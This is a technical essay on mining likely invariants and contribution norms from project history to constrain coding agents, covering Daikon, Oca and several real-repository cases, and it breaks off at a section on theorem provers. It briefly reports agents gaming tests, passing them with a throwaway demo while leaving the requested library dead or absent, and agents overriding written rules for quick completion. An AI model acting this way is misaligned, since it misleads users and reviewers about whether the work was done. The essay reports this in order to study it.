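# Inferring rules from a project's history to constrain coding agents

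## What a coding agent is not told about a project

Specification mining is a group of software engineering techniques for inferring rules about a program from records of its development and use. These records include logs of the program's runs, source code, change history, documentation, and discussions in which reviewers accepted or refused a change. The rules can concern what the program does (this function never returns a negative number) or how contributors should change it (every new feature needs an entry in the changelog). Any statement that such a technique reports is called a mined rule, and the software that reports it is called a miner.

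Language models now write many of the changes to software, which gives mining rules from a project's history a possible new use. A person who asks a model to fix a bug describes the bug but seldom lists everything that has to stay the same, and in an old project probably couldn't. Mined rules might supply some of that list automatically.

### How an agent works and how a change enters a project

A coding agent is a language model that reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands to complete a programming task. In *What is agentic engineering?*, the programmer Simon Willison gives a short definition: "Agents run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A language model by itself only continues text, so it needs other software to run the tools, which Willison calls a harness in *How coding agents work*. The harness sends the model the user's request and descriptions of tools, such as one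 that opens a file and one that runs a command. The model outputs a request to use a tool, the harness runs the tool and sends back the result, and this repeats until the model has finished.

The project's files are kept in a repository, along with a record of past changes. Each entry in that record is called a commit. GitHub, a company that hosts many repositories, compares making a commit to saving a file, except that each commit has its own identifier and records who changed what and when. Contributors who want their commits in the main version open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge them. During code review, other people read the proposal, comment on particular lines and ask for changes. The review ends when a maintainer, someone with authority over the project, merges or rejects the proposal.

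Most projects also have a test suite, a collection of small programs that run parts of the software on chosen inputs and compare the output with the expected result. The expected result serves as the oracle, the testers' term for whatever determines whether an observed behaviour is correct. Many projects run their tests automatically after each commit, a practice called continuous integration (GitHub glossary).

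GitHub counted 110 million pull requests in September 2026 that began with an agent's draft, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). They made up over 40% of the month's total, up from 17% in March.

### What the tests leave unchecked

Researchers usually grade coding agents by tests. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, takes its tasks from real issues (problem reports) in open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, a model gets the text of an issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch, or set of edits. The graders then run tests that failed before the fix and should now pass, and tests that passed before and should still pass. The second set is meant to catch regressions, where a change accidentally breaks something that used to work, but it can catch only those that someone has written a test for.

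*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Jinja, a Python library that fills in text templates. An agent running the model Qwen 3.5 Flash was asked to extend one of Jinja's functions so that it could group items ignoring case. The agent made the change, wrote tests for it, updated the function's description and passed all 171 functional checks. But it did not add a changelog entry, which Jinja's contribution guide requires but the task description did not mention. Requirements like this are called norms, which are project-specific requirements, recommendations or conventions about how contributors make, test and document changes.

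A second case from the same paper concerns the code's behavior, not just paperwork. Tiktoken is a library that splits text into the units a language model reads. Its encoder fails on text containing surrogates, which are codes that normally come in pairs to represent one character. The existing code catches the failure, repairs the text and tries again. An agent running DeepSeek V4 Flash added a way to encode text in chunks. It kept the repair in the existing encoding method, as the task instructed, but left it out of the new one, and all 18 functional checks still passed.

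Other requirements concern design. A contributor to Pydantic, a data-validation library, wrote a working feature, but a reviewer objected that it changed a public interface and would break programs written for the old format. The reviewer suggested adding a parameter instead, and the contributor did so. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to distinguish two tests for the same change: whether the new feature works, and whether code written for the old format still works. The contributor's first version could pass the first test but fail the second.

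*Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a telling case from the history of Django, a framework for building websites. Somebody reported that database queries were returning duplicate results. A contributor fixed the problem by calling a function named distinct(), the tests passed, and the maintainers accepted the patch. They later removed it because distinct() did not handle the duplicates correctly on PostgreSQL, one of the databases Django supports. The issue stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers compared three solutions and chose one that differed from the original patch. When Yu and colleagues gave the issue to an agent built on Gemini 3 Pro, it used distinct() and passed every test in the benchmark. By the paper's account, the project had recorded the problem with distinct() years before the version of the code that the agent worked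 on.

Such cases appear to be common. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing patches written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, though their reasons included bugs and departures from a project's standards.

More tests would help, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, but a test compares something observable with an expected value, and some requirements cannot be checked that way. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) points out that two patches can produce the same expected output while following different policies, only one of which the organisation allows. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that developers write the tests in a pull request to validate one specific change, so these tests may reject other sound solutions. Agents can also satisfy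 the tests without doing what the user asked. In the experiments of *Building to the Test* (2026), agents with access to the tests passed them with a throwaway demo and left the requested library dead or absent.

Many projects therefore keep a file of written instructions for agents, under a name such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Someone has to write this file, and it may need to cover many rules. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) used a language model to go through the documentation of twelve projects and kept 823 policies that were mandatory and checkable by a program, an average of nearly seventy per project. One limits the summary line of a commit to fewer than 71 characters. The count includes only rules that people had already written down. According to Yu and colleagues, design constraints are rarely written down. A single review comment may mix several of them, and the reasoning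 behind one constraint may be scattered over several pull requests.

### Specifications, invariants and the two ways a miner can fail

A specification is a statement of what a program should do. A short program from David Gries's textbook *The Science of Programming* will serve as an example. It adds up the n numbers in a list b and leaves the total in s, so its specification in words is "s ends up as the sum of the list". Programmers make such statements exact by tying them to a point in the run:

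- A precondition must hold when a piece of code starts. Here it is n ≥ 0.
- A postcondition must hold when the code finishes. Here it is s = b[0] + b[1] + … + b[n−1].
- An invariant holds every time the run reaches a given point. Gries's program moves through the list with a counter i, and whenever it returns to the top of its loop, 0 ≤ i ≤ n and s is the sum of the first i numbers.

With the list 3, 5, 2, the pair (i, s) takes the values (0, 0), (1, 3), (2, 8) and (3, 10), and the invariant holds for all four. When i reaches n, the invariant becomes the postcondition. Researchers who mine program runs also treat preconditions and postconditions as invariants, at the entry and exit of a piece of code.

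A miner's precision is the share of its reported rules that are correct. Its recall, or coverage, is the share of the project's important rules that it reports. If a project has 50 important rules, and a miner reports 15 of them and 5 incorrect rules, its precision is 15/20, or 75%, and its recall is 15/50, or 30%. A miner that reports only the rules with the most evidence tends to gain precision and lose recall.

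The two kinds of failure also have different effects. A wrong rule, one that states no property the program or project should have, can cause a false alarm, which is a warning about a good change. When a rule is missing, there is no warning, so a bad change goes through and nobody learns that there was something to check.

### The proposal of 1999

*Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 1999) introduced the idea of inferring invariants to help people who change programs. Ernst and colleagues reasoned that a program's correct behaviour rests on assumptions, which programmers can easily break if they don't know about them. Explicit invariants would protect against this, but existing programs hardly ever contain any. They therefore ran programs on many inputs and used a tool, which they later named Daikon, to report conditions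 that held in every run. These conditions are called likely invariants because they may not hold in general.

They first tried the tool on programs whose specifications they knew, including the array sum above. It recovered all of Gries's stated conditions. It also reported that n equals the length of the list, which the program depends on but the textbook had left out, even though the book is about deriving programs from specifications. The tool also reported that n lay between 7 and 13, but only because the test lists had those lengths. Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (2001), in the journal version of *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution*, class this second kind of result as a property of the test suite. The limits on n disappeared when they ran the program on a different set of lists.

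In a harder trial, the researchers changed an undocumented 563-line C program that searches text for a pattern and replaces what it finds. Its patterns could contain a star, meaning "zero or more of these", and the researchers wanted to add a plus, meaning "one or more". They planned to copy and adapt the function that handled the star. From reading the code, they believed that a loop in this function ran on every call. The inferred invariants did not support this, and when the researchers looked up the runs responsible, they found an existing bug in which some patterns overran the 100 places the program reserved for them without producing an error. Their belief about which of two position markers always came first was also false. The researchers say that discovering this kept them from introducing new bugs with their change.

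After making the change, the researchers inferred the invariants again. Most were the same as before, but the researchers had to decide what each difference meant. For instance, the star function had always moved a marker forward by exactly one place, whereas the new plus function moved it by at least two. They judged this to be right, since the plus copies a whole pattern and the compiled form of a pattern is at least two characters long.

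The researchers made the change themselves, on one small program, and conceded that careful reading and other analyses could have revealed everything they learned. The situation they described has since become much more common. A coding agent that opens an unfamiliar repository is in roughly the same position as those programmers with the C file. It has the code, a request and some tests, but it lacks the memory of past decisions that a long-serving maintainer brings to a review.

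### The case for mined guardrails in five premises

A guardrail is a rule applied to an agent. It can be advice the agent reads, a check it must run, or a gate that blocks its change. The case for mining guardrails from a project's history, rather than having people write them, rests on five largely separate premises. The case would be weaker if any one of them failed.

1. The project's record holds evidence of what a change must preserve. The Django history is a good example of such evidence. One might doubt that it is typical, because some rules exist only in the minds of experts, and *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* describes patches that break a domain rule which nobody has ever written into the repository.

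2. The rules that a miner reports are mostly correct. The range from 7 to 13 shows how a miner can mistake an accident of the data for a rule. The doubt is a serious one for the oldest tool in the field, since Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg (2026), in *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection*, inspected a sample of Daikon's invariants by hand and found that 76% did not hold in general, against 18% for their new tool Oca, in which a language model proposes the candidates.

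3. The reported rules include the ones that matter. A miner could be right every time and report only trivialities. Even the better of the two tools gives grounds for doubt here, because Oca's invariants exposed 9 of 25 real bugs when Arvan and colleagues used them as properties for automated testing (Daikon's exposed 4).

4. It is possible to tell a breach of a rule from an intended change, meaning a difference that the people responsible for the project wanted. Almost every useful change makes something untrue that was true before, and a correct rule causes a false alarm if ending it was the purpose of the change. A sceptic can point out that in 1999 the programmers settled this themselves, from their knowledge of what they were trying to do, and that a miner working from past behaviour has no access to that knowledge.

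5. Agents that receive the rules, or whose changes must satisfy them, do better work than agents without them. Agents do not always follow a rule they have in writing: *ContextCov* (2026) distinguishes omission, where the rule gets no attention while the model writes, from override, where the agent puts common local code patterns or quick completion of the task ahead of it. There is also reason to doubt that rules are harmless when agents do read them, since in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) one of four agents lost a third of its pass rate under a rules file that barely affected the other three.

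## Which properties a change must preserve

Some of what a miner reports about a program has to survive every later change, and some of it matters to nobody. Ernst, Perkins and colleagues (2007), in *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants*, show this with a small piece of Java code called StackAr. It is a stack, a list where a program adds and removes items at the same end. StackAr keeps its items in an array of fixed size, and a number named topOfStack marks the last filled place. After a short test run, Daikon reported these conditions among others:

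- topOfStack lies between −1 (an empty stack) and the last place in the array.
- Every place beyond topOfStack holds null, Java's marker for "nothing here".
- No item in the stack is null.

The stack would break if topOfStack left that range. The places beyond topOfStack are null because the code clears each one after removing its item, so that Java can reclaim the memory. The stack would still return the right items without this step. The third condition held only because the test program never put a null on the stack, and StackAr itself doesn't require it. Ernst and colleagues conclude that a specification mined from runs reflects a mixture of the program's goal, its particular implementation and the inputs it received.

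### Observed, relied-on and intended behaviour

Sorting such a list requires separating observed, relied-on and intended behaviour. Observed behaviour is what the program did in the runs that the miner recorded. Relied-on behaviour is what the program must keep doing because some user or calling code depends on it. Intended behaviour is what the maintainers want the program to do.

All three often occur together. For example, tiktoken's GPT-2 encoding turns "hello world" into the numbers 31373 and 995, a test in the project's *test_encoding.py* checks this, and a model trained on those numbers depends on them staying the same. But each of the three can also occur without the other two.

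The array-sum program from the 1999 study provides an example of behaviour that is merely observed. Its test lists held random numbers from −100 to 100. For the start of the program, the tool reported that every number was at least −100, but gave no upper limit. The tool reports a limit only if the values near that limit pass a statistical test, and in these 100 lists only the lower limit happened to pass. Ernst and colleagues remark that another set of lists might have produced the upper limit, both or neither. Adding up a list doesn't require its numbers to be at least −100, and Gries's specification contains no such condition.

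Users can also rely on behaviour that nobody promised them, which engineers at Google call Hyrum's law. Once an API (the set of functions that a piece of software offers to other programs) has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody". Google's example is the order in which a hash-based set returns its items. Most programmers know that the order is arbitrary, yet code comes to depend on it. Some languages therefore shuffle the order deliberately, and Google reports that some code now uses the shuffling as a source of random numbers.

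Kennelly (2025), in *Performance Tip of the Week #93*, describes a case at Google. GoodFastHash is a function that turns data into a number for fast lookup, and a comment in its code told users that the algorithm might change from time to time. Some tests still came to depend on the order it produced, and production systems used its numbers to label stored results, which only works if the numbers stay the same. These dependencies held up improvements to the function. A miner that ran only the function's own tests, on one version, would probably miss that production systems relied on the numbers staying the same, a property the function was not intended to have.

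Users can come to depend on a bug in the same way. SQLite is a database engine that developers build into their applications. The SQL standard forbids empty values in a table's primary key, the column or group of columns that identifies each row. SQLite allows them, which its developers call a bug. They kept it because so many databases depended on it by the time they discovered it. According to documentation quoted in *Difference on NULL when WITHOUT ROWID* (Raymond, 2020), they do enforce the standard in a newer type of table.

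"What the maintainers intend" can mean either the behaviour they would have chosen or the behaviour they have decided to keep. Someone making a change should go by the second. For example, a patch that made SQLite reject NULL in every primary key would follow the SQL standard but break existing databases.

Such a decision can also change over time. SQLite accepts text in double quotes, which the SQL standard reserves for names such as column names, so a misspelled column name can pass as ordinary text without an error. The developers regret allowing this. In 2019 they added a warning and, later that year, a way to switch the behaviour off. In 2023 they switched it off by default in SQLite's command-line program, though applications that need it can still use it.

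Finally, behaviour can be intended without being observed or widely relied on. SQLite's developers acknowledge that it gives the wrong priority to the comma, one of SQL's several ways of combining tables in a query. This affects the result only if a query mixes commas with certain other ways of combining tables, and they say such queries are rare. A miner that inferred rules from the results of such queries would learn the wrong priority, and hardly any user would notice if the developers corrected it.

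### What the rules are about

Mined rules also differ in subject, and the subject largely determines what evidence a rule leaves behind and whether a machine can check it.

The values that variables take during runs provide evidence for rules about behaviour at a program point, such as the limits on topOfStack. Comments, documentation and tests may also support these rules. They are the easiest rules to check, because a programmer can insert the condition into the code and have the program report any run that breaks it. That check covers only the inputs that somebody tries, but tools that analyse the code without running it can sometimes prove that a condition always holds.

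API rules govern the order of calls and which calls belong in pairs, such as opening and closing a file. Evidence for them appears as repeated patterns in recorded call sequences and in callers' source code. Machines can check many of these rules. At Google, for example, programmers mark which data needs a lock (to stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at once), and the compiler rejects code that uses the data without holding the lock. Kennelly notes that these marks cannot express some subtle but correct uses of locks, so this kind of check could also reject correct code.

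An API's rules can be stricter than ordinary runs show. Programs step through the entries in Google's hash table SwissMap using markers called iterators. Adding an entry sometimes rearranges the table and invalidates existing iterators. Because this happens only sometimes, code that keeps using an old iterator often works, and a miner might well infer that this is allowed. In special test builds, Google therefore treats an iterator as invalid after any addition that could have rearranged the table, even if it didn't.

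Some files must change together, such as the source file for a function and the page that documents it. The evidence for this is that the two files appear in the same commits more often than chance would explain. A program can easily check whether a change touches both files, but it is much harder to tell whether a particular change needed to. Files may also share a commit for irrelevant reasons, such as somebody reformatting the whole project.

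Design constraints limit how a developer may solve a problem. Yu and colleagues give the example of a project where certain methods must pass errors up to their callers instead of handling them on the spot. The evidence for such constraints is mostly in code review discussions, since the final commits may contain no trace of a design that reviewers rejected. Yu and colleagues record each constraint as a problem with one or more options, and note the conditions under which each option is suitable. In the Django case, reviewers finally chose a function called Exists() over distinct().

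No simple program can check most of these constraints, because developers can implement the same decision in quite different code. Yu and colleagues therefore use a language model to compare a patch with the constraint. However, these constraints partly overlap with requirements on behaviour. A test run on PostgreSQL might have caught the fault in distinct(), though it would not have shown which alternative the project should prefer.

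Evidence of contribution norms appears in contribution guides, configuration files, automated workflows and the conventions followed in existing code. He et al., who reported the Jinja and Tiktoken cases, describe each norm by what contributors must do, which files it covers, when it applies and what exceptions it has. They also grade its authority as required, recommended or observed, where "observed" means that only existing code supports it. Their categories overlap with the other kinds of rule because they include runtime behaviour and public interfaces as well as changelogs and code style.

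Machines can check some parts of a norm and not others. Contributors to PyInstaller, a tool for packaging Python programs, record a change by adding a file whose name follows a fixed pattern, such as news/42.feature.rst for a new feature in pull request 42. A program can easily verify the name. But according to PyInstaller's *Changelog Entries*, the norm applies only to "noteworthy" changes, and somebody has to judge whether a change is noteworthy.

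He and colleagues measured a similar limit in their automated checks. They built patches that followed the norms and others that deliberately broke them. The checks accepted every patch that followed the norms and caught 302 of 341 violations. The 39 they missed all involved misleading documentation, because the checks could detect that a document had changed but not whether its new text was true.

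### Tiktoken: a rule that reaches beyond the code that was run

The agent that added chunked encoding to tiktoken left out the repair for surrogate codes. Tiktoken's developers had announced this repair in the changelog for version 0.3.3, saying that the library would try to convert surrogate pairs into the characters they represent and would replace unpaired surrogates with the standard replacement character. The project's tests cover both cases, so the behaviour was both intended and observed.

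However, the test for surrogates calls only the main encoding method. A miner that observes this test could report that the method accepts surrogates, but the agent's patch would satisfy that rule because it didn't change the repair in that method. To catch the omission, the rule has to cover every method that passes text to the same underlying encoder, including methods that nobody has written yet. He and colleagues infer this wider scope from the existing code and the comment that explains it. No run could have shown it directly, because the new method had never been run and had no users.

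The same tests could also suggest a rule that conflicts with the repair. Several encode a text, decode the result and require the original text back. Because the texts match in every run, a miner might infer that decoding always restores the original. That is false for an unpaired surrogate, which comes back as the replacement character. An agent that took the rule literally might remove the repair to comply. There may also be further evidence, since a comment at the top of tiktoken's test file mentions additional tests that are not public.

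### Jinja: a requirement with no effect on the program

The missing changelog entry in Jinja is the opposite case, because the maintainers had written down exactly what they wanted. In their contribution guide, they tell contributors to include tests, update the relevant documentation, add an entry to CHANGES.rst and mark the change in the function's description.

A tool that infers rules from program runs could not find this requirement, because Jinja behaves the same with or without the entry. Past commits would offer some evidence, since code changes often come with changes to CHANGES.rst, but the guide is needed to show that this is an obligation and not just a habit.

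A program can also check compliance with most of the guide's other instructions, at least partly. It can verify the formatting and the 72-character limit on lines of documentation. Contributors must make sure that a new test fails without their patch, and a program can check this by running the test on the old code. It can also confirm that CHANGES.rst has a new entry, but it would struggle to judge whether the entry is accurate.

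### Math-105: a useful rule that is slightly wrong

Math-105 is a bug in a Java mathematics library, taken from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs with their fixes. The faulty method returns the sum of squared errors for a regression line, which is a straight line fitted to a set of points. This sum adds up the squares of each point's vertical distance from the line, so it cannot be negative. But the method computes it by subtracting one number from another, and when the two are almost equal, rounding can make the result slightly negative. For one input it returned about −7.1 × 10⁻¹⁵.

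According to the method's documentation, it should return zero when rounding makes the result negative, and NaN ("not a number") when there are too few points to fit a line. Arvan and colleagues used the bug to test whether mined invariants expose known faults. From test runs that did not trigger the bug, Daikon and Oca both inferred that the result is at least zero. The faulty input breaks this rule, so both tools expose the bug. The developers fixed the bug by having the method return the larger of zero and the computed value.

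In Java, though, NaN does not count as greater than or equal to zero, so the rule also rejects NaN, which the documentation explicitly allows. The rule still held throughout the corrected version's full test suite, apparently because no test made the method return NaN. If the project blocked every change that broke this rule, it could block a change that only added a test for too few points. Oca also inferred that the result is either NaN or at least zero, which fits the documentation.

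Both parts of the documented behaviour matter to callers. A program that takes the square root of the result would get NaN from a tiny negative number and could then mistake a rounding error for a shortage of points. The simpler rule protects such a program from the rounding error, but it is still an incorrect description of what the method should do.

### What a miner has to infer

A miner directly observes only what the program and its contributors did. It has to infer what people rely on and what the maintainers intend.

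A miner can identify which behavior callers rely on by examining how their code uses a function's result. This works best inside a single repository. The users Hyrum's law describes are often elsewhere, in other companies' programs or in databases already in circulation, and a project's developers may learn of them only when a change breaks something.

A miner reading Jinja's contribution guide finds a statement of the maintainers' intention, which is much better evidence than a pattern in the commits. But it still has to work out where the statement applies and whether it is still in force. One example from He and colleagues is an instruction to use pytest, a testing tool, for new tests. If a miner turned this into a rule for all existing tests, the rule would be wrong even though the miner had quoted the instruction correctly.

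Maintainers can make the inference easier by varying whatever they don't want to promise. After the trouble with GoodFastHash, Google built a random element into its successor, absl::Hash, so that neither tests nor production systems could easily depend on particular values. Kennelly reports that Google has since been able to replace the whole algorithm. Similar randomness in SwissMap makes some tables slower to copy. Such randomness should also help a miner that compares several runs, since the numbers would differ between runs and leave no fixed value to mistake for a rule.

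## Inferring invariants from program runs

Daikon, the tool from the 1999 study, infers invariants by elimination. It starts with a long list of conditions that might hold at a given point in a program and discards any that fail in a run. Later tools also propose conditions and then filter them, but some use a language model to propose them, and some use a theorem prover to filter them. The choice of filter matters when constraining an agent because it determines what a surviving condition is evidence of.

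### How Daikon works

Daikon first instruments the program, adding code that records the values of its variables. It adds this code at the entry and exit of every function, and the original version also added it at the top of loops. Each time a run reaches one of these points, Daikon gets a sample containing the values of all the variables in use there. At an exit, the sample also includes the return value and the values that the arguments had on entry. Ernst and colleagues reported in 1999 that this recording could slow a program down by more than a factor of ten.

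Daikon then computes more values from the recorded ones, such as the length of a list, its sum, its largest item and the item at position i. It could recover Gries's postcondition for the array-sum program because it treated the sum of b as another variable, so it only had to find that this variable always equalled s.

Daikon's candidate invariants come from templates, which are conditions with gaps for variables and constants. Ernst and colleagues (2001) list templates such as x = a, a ≤ x ≤ b, x ≠ 0, x < y, y = ax + b, "x leaves the remainder a when divided by b" and "this list is sorted". The 2007 version of Daikon had 75 templates. Daikon fills the gaps with every suitable combination of variables and takes the constants from the data. Two samples are enough to fix a and b in y = ax + b, and any further sample can refute the resulting equation.

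Daikon checks the candidates against one sample at a time and drops a candidate as soon as a sample contradicts it. Most candidates fail early, but the running time still grows with the number of program points, the size of the test suite and the square of the number of variables at each point. Ernst and colleagues later reduced the number of checks by 99%, mostly by skipping redundant candidates. If x always equals y, for instance, anything true of x is also true of y.

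Some conditions hold but have no meaning. For example, a temperature may always be smaller than the number of seconds since 1970, but no programmer needs to know this. To avoid reporting such conditions, Daikon can work out which variables hold related kinds of quantity and compare only those.

### Ruling out coincidences

Other conditions survive only because there were too few samples. Suppose a variable x has taken values between −10 and 10 but has never been 0. The program may depend on this, perhaps because it divides by x, or 0 may be missing by chance.

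Ernst and colleagues give the same test for this in the 1999 and 2001 papers. They assume that the values of x are spread evenly over a range of r whole numbers that includes 0. Each sample then has a 1/r chance of being 0, so the probability that s samples all miss it is

(1 − 1/r)^s

Daikon reports x ≠ 0 only if this probability is below a threshold, which was 0.01 in both papers. There are 21 whole numbers from −10 to 10, so r = 21. The probability is 0.0102 after 94 samples and 0.0097 after 95, so Daikon needs 95 samples. It needs more for a wider range, such as 924 if x ranged from −100 to 100.

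The tests for x ≠ y and for remainders work in a similar way. For a limit such as x ≤ b, Daikon counts how often values near b occur. It reports the limit if they all occur about as often as they would in an even spread, or if b occurs much more often than that. A program that replaces every larger value with b would produce the second pattern.

The formula also assumes that the samples are independent, which they were not in the loop of the array-sum program. Ernst and colleagues' tool reported that the first item in the list was never 0 at the top of the loop. This item had ranged from −99 to 96, so r was 196, and the runs had reached that point 1,107 times, which gives a probability of about 0.003. But the first item doesn't change during the loop, so the 100 lists provided only 100 independent samples. With s = 100 the probability is 0.60, and the tool rightly made no such report for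 the start of the program. The researchers later changed Daikon so that it doesn't count an unchanged value again on each pass through the loop.

Ernst and colleagues point out that passing the statistical test does not make a rule probably true. It only makes chance an unlikely explanation for the pattern, and the way the program's tests were written may be a much better one. If no test uses 0, for example, even ten thousand samples can't show whether the program allows it. The threshold of 0.01 is also too lenient for practical use, because a tool that checks a million conditions, none of them real rules, could still report about 10,000 of them. The researchers chose 0.01 partly to show such spurious results, and they recommend a much smaller value.

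### A worked example: the discount function

The following Python function takes a price in whole cents and a discount in percent, and returns the reduced price. The // operator divides and rounds down to a whole number.

```
def discount(price, percent):
    return price - price * percent // 100
```

Suppose that the shop wants this function to accept any price from 0 upwards and any whole percentage from 0 to 100, but that nobody has written this down. The project's tests call the function six times, the last time for a free sample:

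| Call | price | percent | result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1000 | 10 | 900 |
| 2 | 2500 | 20 | 2000 |
| 3 | 4000 | 25 | 3000 |
| 4 | 800 | 50 | 400 |
| 5 | 2000 | 0 | 2000 |
| 6 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Daikon's templates produce many candidates for this function. Here are some of them, with what happens to each:

| Candidate | In the six calls | For everything the shop allows |
|---|---|---|
| result ≤ price | holds | true |
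| result ≥ 0 | holds | true |
| percent ≤ 50 | holds | false, the tests just stop at 50 |
| price is a multiple of 100 | holds | false, the tests use whole dollars |
| percent is a multiple of 5 | holds | false, the tests use round numbers |
| result ≠ percent | holds | false, since 50% off 100 cents leaves 50 |
| result < price | fails in call 5 | false |
| price > percent | fails in call 6 | false, and compares cents with percentages |
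| result = a × price + b | fails in call 3 | false |

In the last row, calls 1 and 2 determine the constants a and b. The resulting line gives 3,100 for call 3, but the function returned 3,000.

Six candidates in the table survive, but only the first two are true, and the six calls don't distinguish them from the other four. One more call, discount(1999, 63), would refute the three wrong rules about price and percent. Ernst and colleagues note that wrong rules like these can help testers by showing exactly which inputs are missing.

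The chance test would remove result ≠ percent. Even with only two possible values, the probability of missing one of them six times in a row is (1/2)^6, or 0.016, which is above the threshold. Daikon would probably also omit the limits, including the correct result ≥ 0, because six samples are weak evidence of where a range ends. Running more tests would restore limits, but they might not be the right ones. If half of a hundred test calls used a 50% discount, the value 50 would occur far more often than it would in an even spread, and Daikon could report percent ≤ 50 as a well-supported limit.

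Not every miner has such a test. The Fuzzing Book's *Mining Function Specifications* builds a small miner in Python for teaching and applies it to a function that adds two values. After three calls, the miner correctly reports that the result is a + b. It also reports that a and b are whole numbers, though the function can add decimals too.

The table also lacks the function's most important rule, that the result equals the price minus the given percentage of it. None of the templates in the 2001 paper has this form. If an agent's patch accidentally halved every discount, all the results would still lie between 0 and the original price, so the patch would satisfy both true rules.

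### Oca: a language model proposes the candidates

Oca keeps Daikon's filter but replaces the templates with a language model. For each entry and exit of a Java method, it sends the model the method's code and a list of the variables available there, and prompts it for up to five conditions written as Java expressions. The prompt also includes one or two worked examples and a description of the method's class, with the class's documentation, fields and other method signatures.

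Arvan and colleagues chose this prompt after testing alternatives on six large Java projects with gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Adding the description of the class raised the number of conditions that survived the tests from 19,273 to 20,518. Because this count treats trivial and important conditions alike, the researchers also read the results for ten methods, and found the conditions from this prompt generally more meaningful. When they instead gave the model recorded inputs and outputs, it sometimes produced conditions about particular values in the recordings. The rule percent ≤ 50 is the sort of condition to expect from a prompt with recorded values. A model that sees only the code of the discount function has no obvious reason to suggest 50, and it could well suggest the full formula.

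One of the ten methods comes from Spring, a framework for Java applications. The method, named convert, turns a collection of items into a single value of a requested type. If the type of the source already fits the requested type, the method returns the source unchanged. Otherwise it normally takes the first item of the collection and converts that. Oca reported this condition for the method's exit:

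```
!sourceType.isAssignableTo(targetType) || result == source
```

In words, either the source type does not fit the target type, or the result is the source itself. The model generated this condition only when the prompt described the class. For the same method, Daikon reported only that the call leaves the `conversionService` field unchanged.

Oca's condition calls isAssignableTo, one of Spring's own methods. Across 11 projects, an average of 28% of the conditions Oca reported called one of the project's own methods. According to Arvan and colleagues, Daikon's templates cannot express any of these conditions, but this may depend partly on settings, because Ernst and colleagues list the results of simple methods such as size() among the values Daikon can examine.

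Language models also propose conditions that are useless or cannot run. For convert, these include a condition with a missing bracket, one about a variable that does not exist yet when the method starts, and one that is true by logic alone. Oca removes many of these with simple checks on the text. It then inserts each remaining candidate between two marker comments in the program and compiles the program. If the compiler reports an error between two markers, Oca deletes the candidate between them and compiles again.

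Each remaining candidate sits inside a wrapper called a probe, which evaluates the candidate's condition whenever a test run reaches it. If the condition is false or causes an error, Oca records the candidate as falsified and stops checking it. Oca reports every candidate that it has checked at least once and that has never failed.

Unlike Daikon, Oca has no chance test, so a condition needs to pass only one check. Arvan and colleagues consider the test unnecessary for a small set of targeted candidates. This seems reasonable as long as most of the model's proposals are well grounded. Daikon tries conditions regardless of what the code is about, so it needs many samples before a surviving condition is meaningful. Oca depends more on the quality of the proposals, and its output doesn't distinguish a condition that passed one check from one that passed thousands.

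### When checking a condition disturbs the program

Daikon compares recorded values after the run, so its checks cannot affect the program. Oca's conditions are code that runs inside the program, which causes three problems.

Checking a condition can change the program's data, for instance if the condition calls a method that removes an item from a list. The change could make a true condition look false, or vice versa. No tool can determine in every case whether a method has such side effects, and the available tools wrongly flag many harmless methods. Oca relies on the program's tests instead. If a test fails after Oca inserts the probes, Oca uses delta debugging, rerunning the test with smaller and smaller sets of candidates until every remaining candidate is needed to reproduce the failure. It then disables those candidates and runs the tests again to confirm that the failure is gone.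 Oca will miss any side effect that no test reveals.

The second problem is that checking one condition can trigger the check of another. For example, the model might propose that when convert exits, a further call to the conversion service returns something other than null. Evaluating this condition starts a new conversion, which may reach another method with its own probes. Those probes would then check their conditions against a call that the program never made by itself, and two methods could trigger each other's probes forever. Oca therefore skips any probe it reaches while evaluating another condition on the same thread (a single sequence of execution).

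Finally, evaluating a condition may never finish. Oca stops a run that produces no output for too long or exceeds its time limit. It then disables the condition the run was evaluating and starts again with twice the time, up to a maximum. If a run reaches the maximum while no condition is being evaluated, Oca by default disables the last one it checked.

### What the two tools cost

Arvan and colleagues ran both tools on 11 Java projects:

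| | Daikon | Oca |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2,817 minutes | 566 minutes |
| Disk space | 827 GB | 27 GB |
| Language model use | none | about 107 million tokens, or $55 |
| Conditions reported | about 1.1 million | about 54,000 |

A few projects account for most of Daikon's totals. The networking library Netty took more than half of its time, and the data platform Hudi used more than four fifths of its disk space. Daikon was the faster tool on four of the projects, and on Spring it needed about 2 minutes against Oca's 91. But the totals leave out some of Daikon's failures. It could not process full recordings for three projects, so the researchers gave it a sample of the runs. The full recording for Netty had taken 60 hours and filled 2.3 terabytes before Daikon failed on it.

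The researchers warn against judging quality by the number of conditions, because Oca's count depends on how many it requests from the model. The number still matters to anyone using the output, since neither a maintainer nor an agent could read a million conditions, and even 54,000 would need sorting.

### What survival shows when the filter is a set of runs

A surviving condition held for every input in the tests but, like percent ≤ 50, it may describe only the tests. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which Daikon inferred conditions for a function that returns the absolute value of a number. A typical condition was that if the input is one of three observed numbers, the output is one of three observed outputs. This is true of the runs but hardly restricts what the function may do with any other input.

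Inferring invariants from runs works on any program with tests, however complicated its code. It can also reveal how the rest of a project uses a function, which is information the function's own code doesn't contain.

### What a proof adds

A theorem prover can check a condition for all inputs. OpenJML, a verifier for Java, translates a method and its stated conditions into logical formulas. A solver then tries to prove that no input can violate the conditions.

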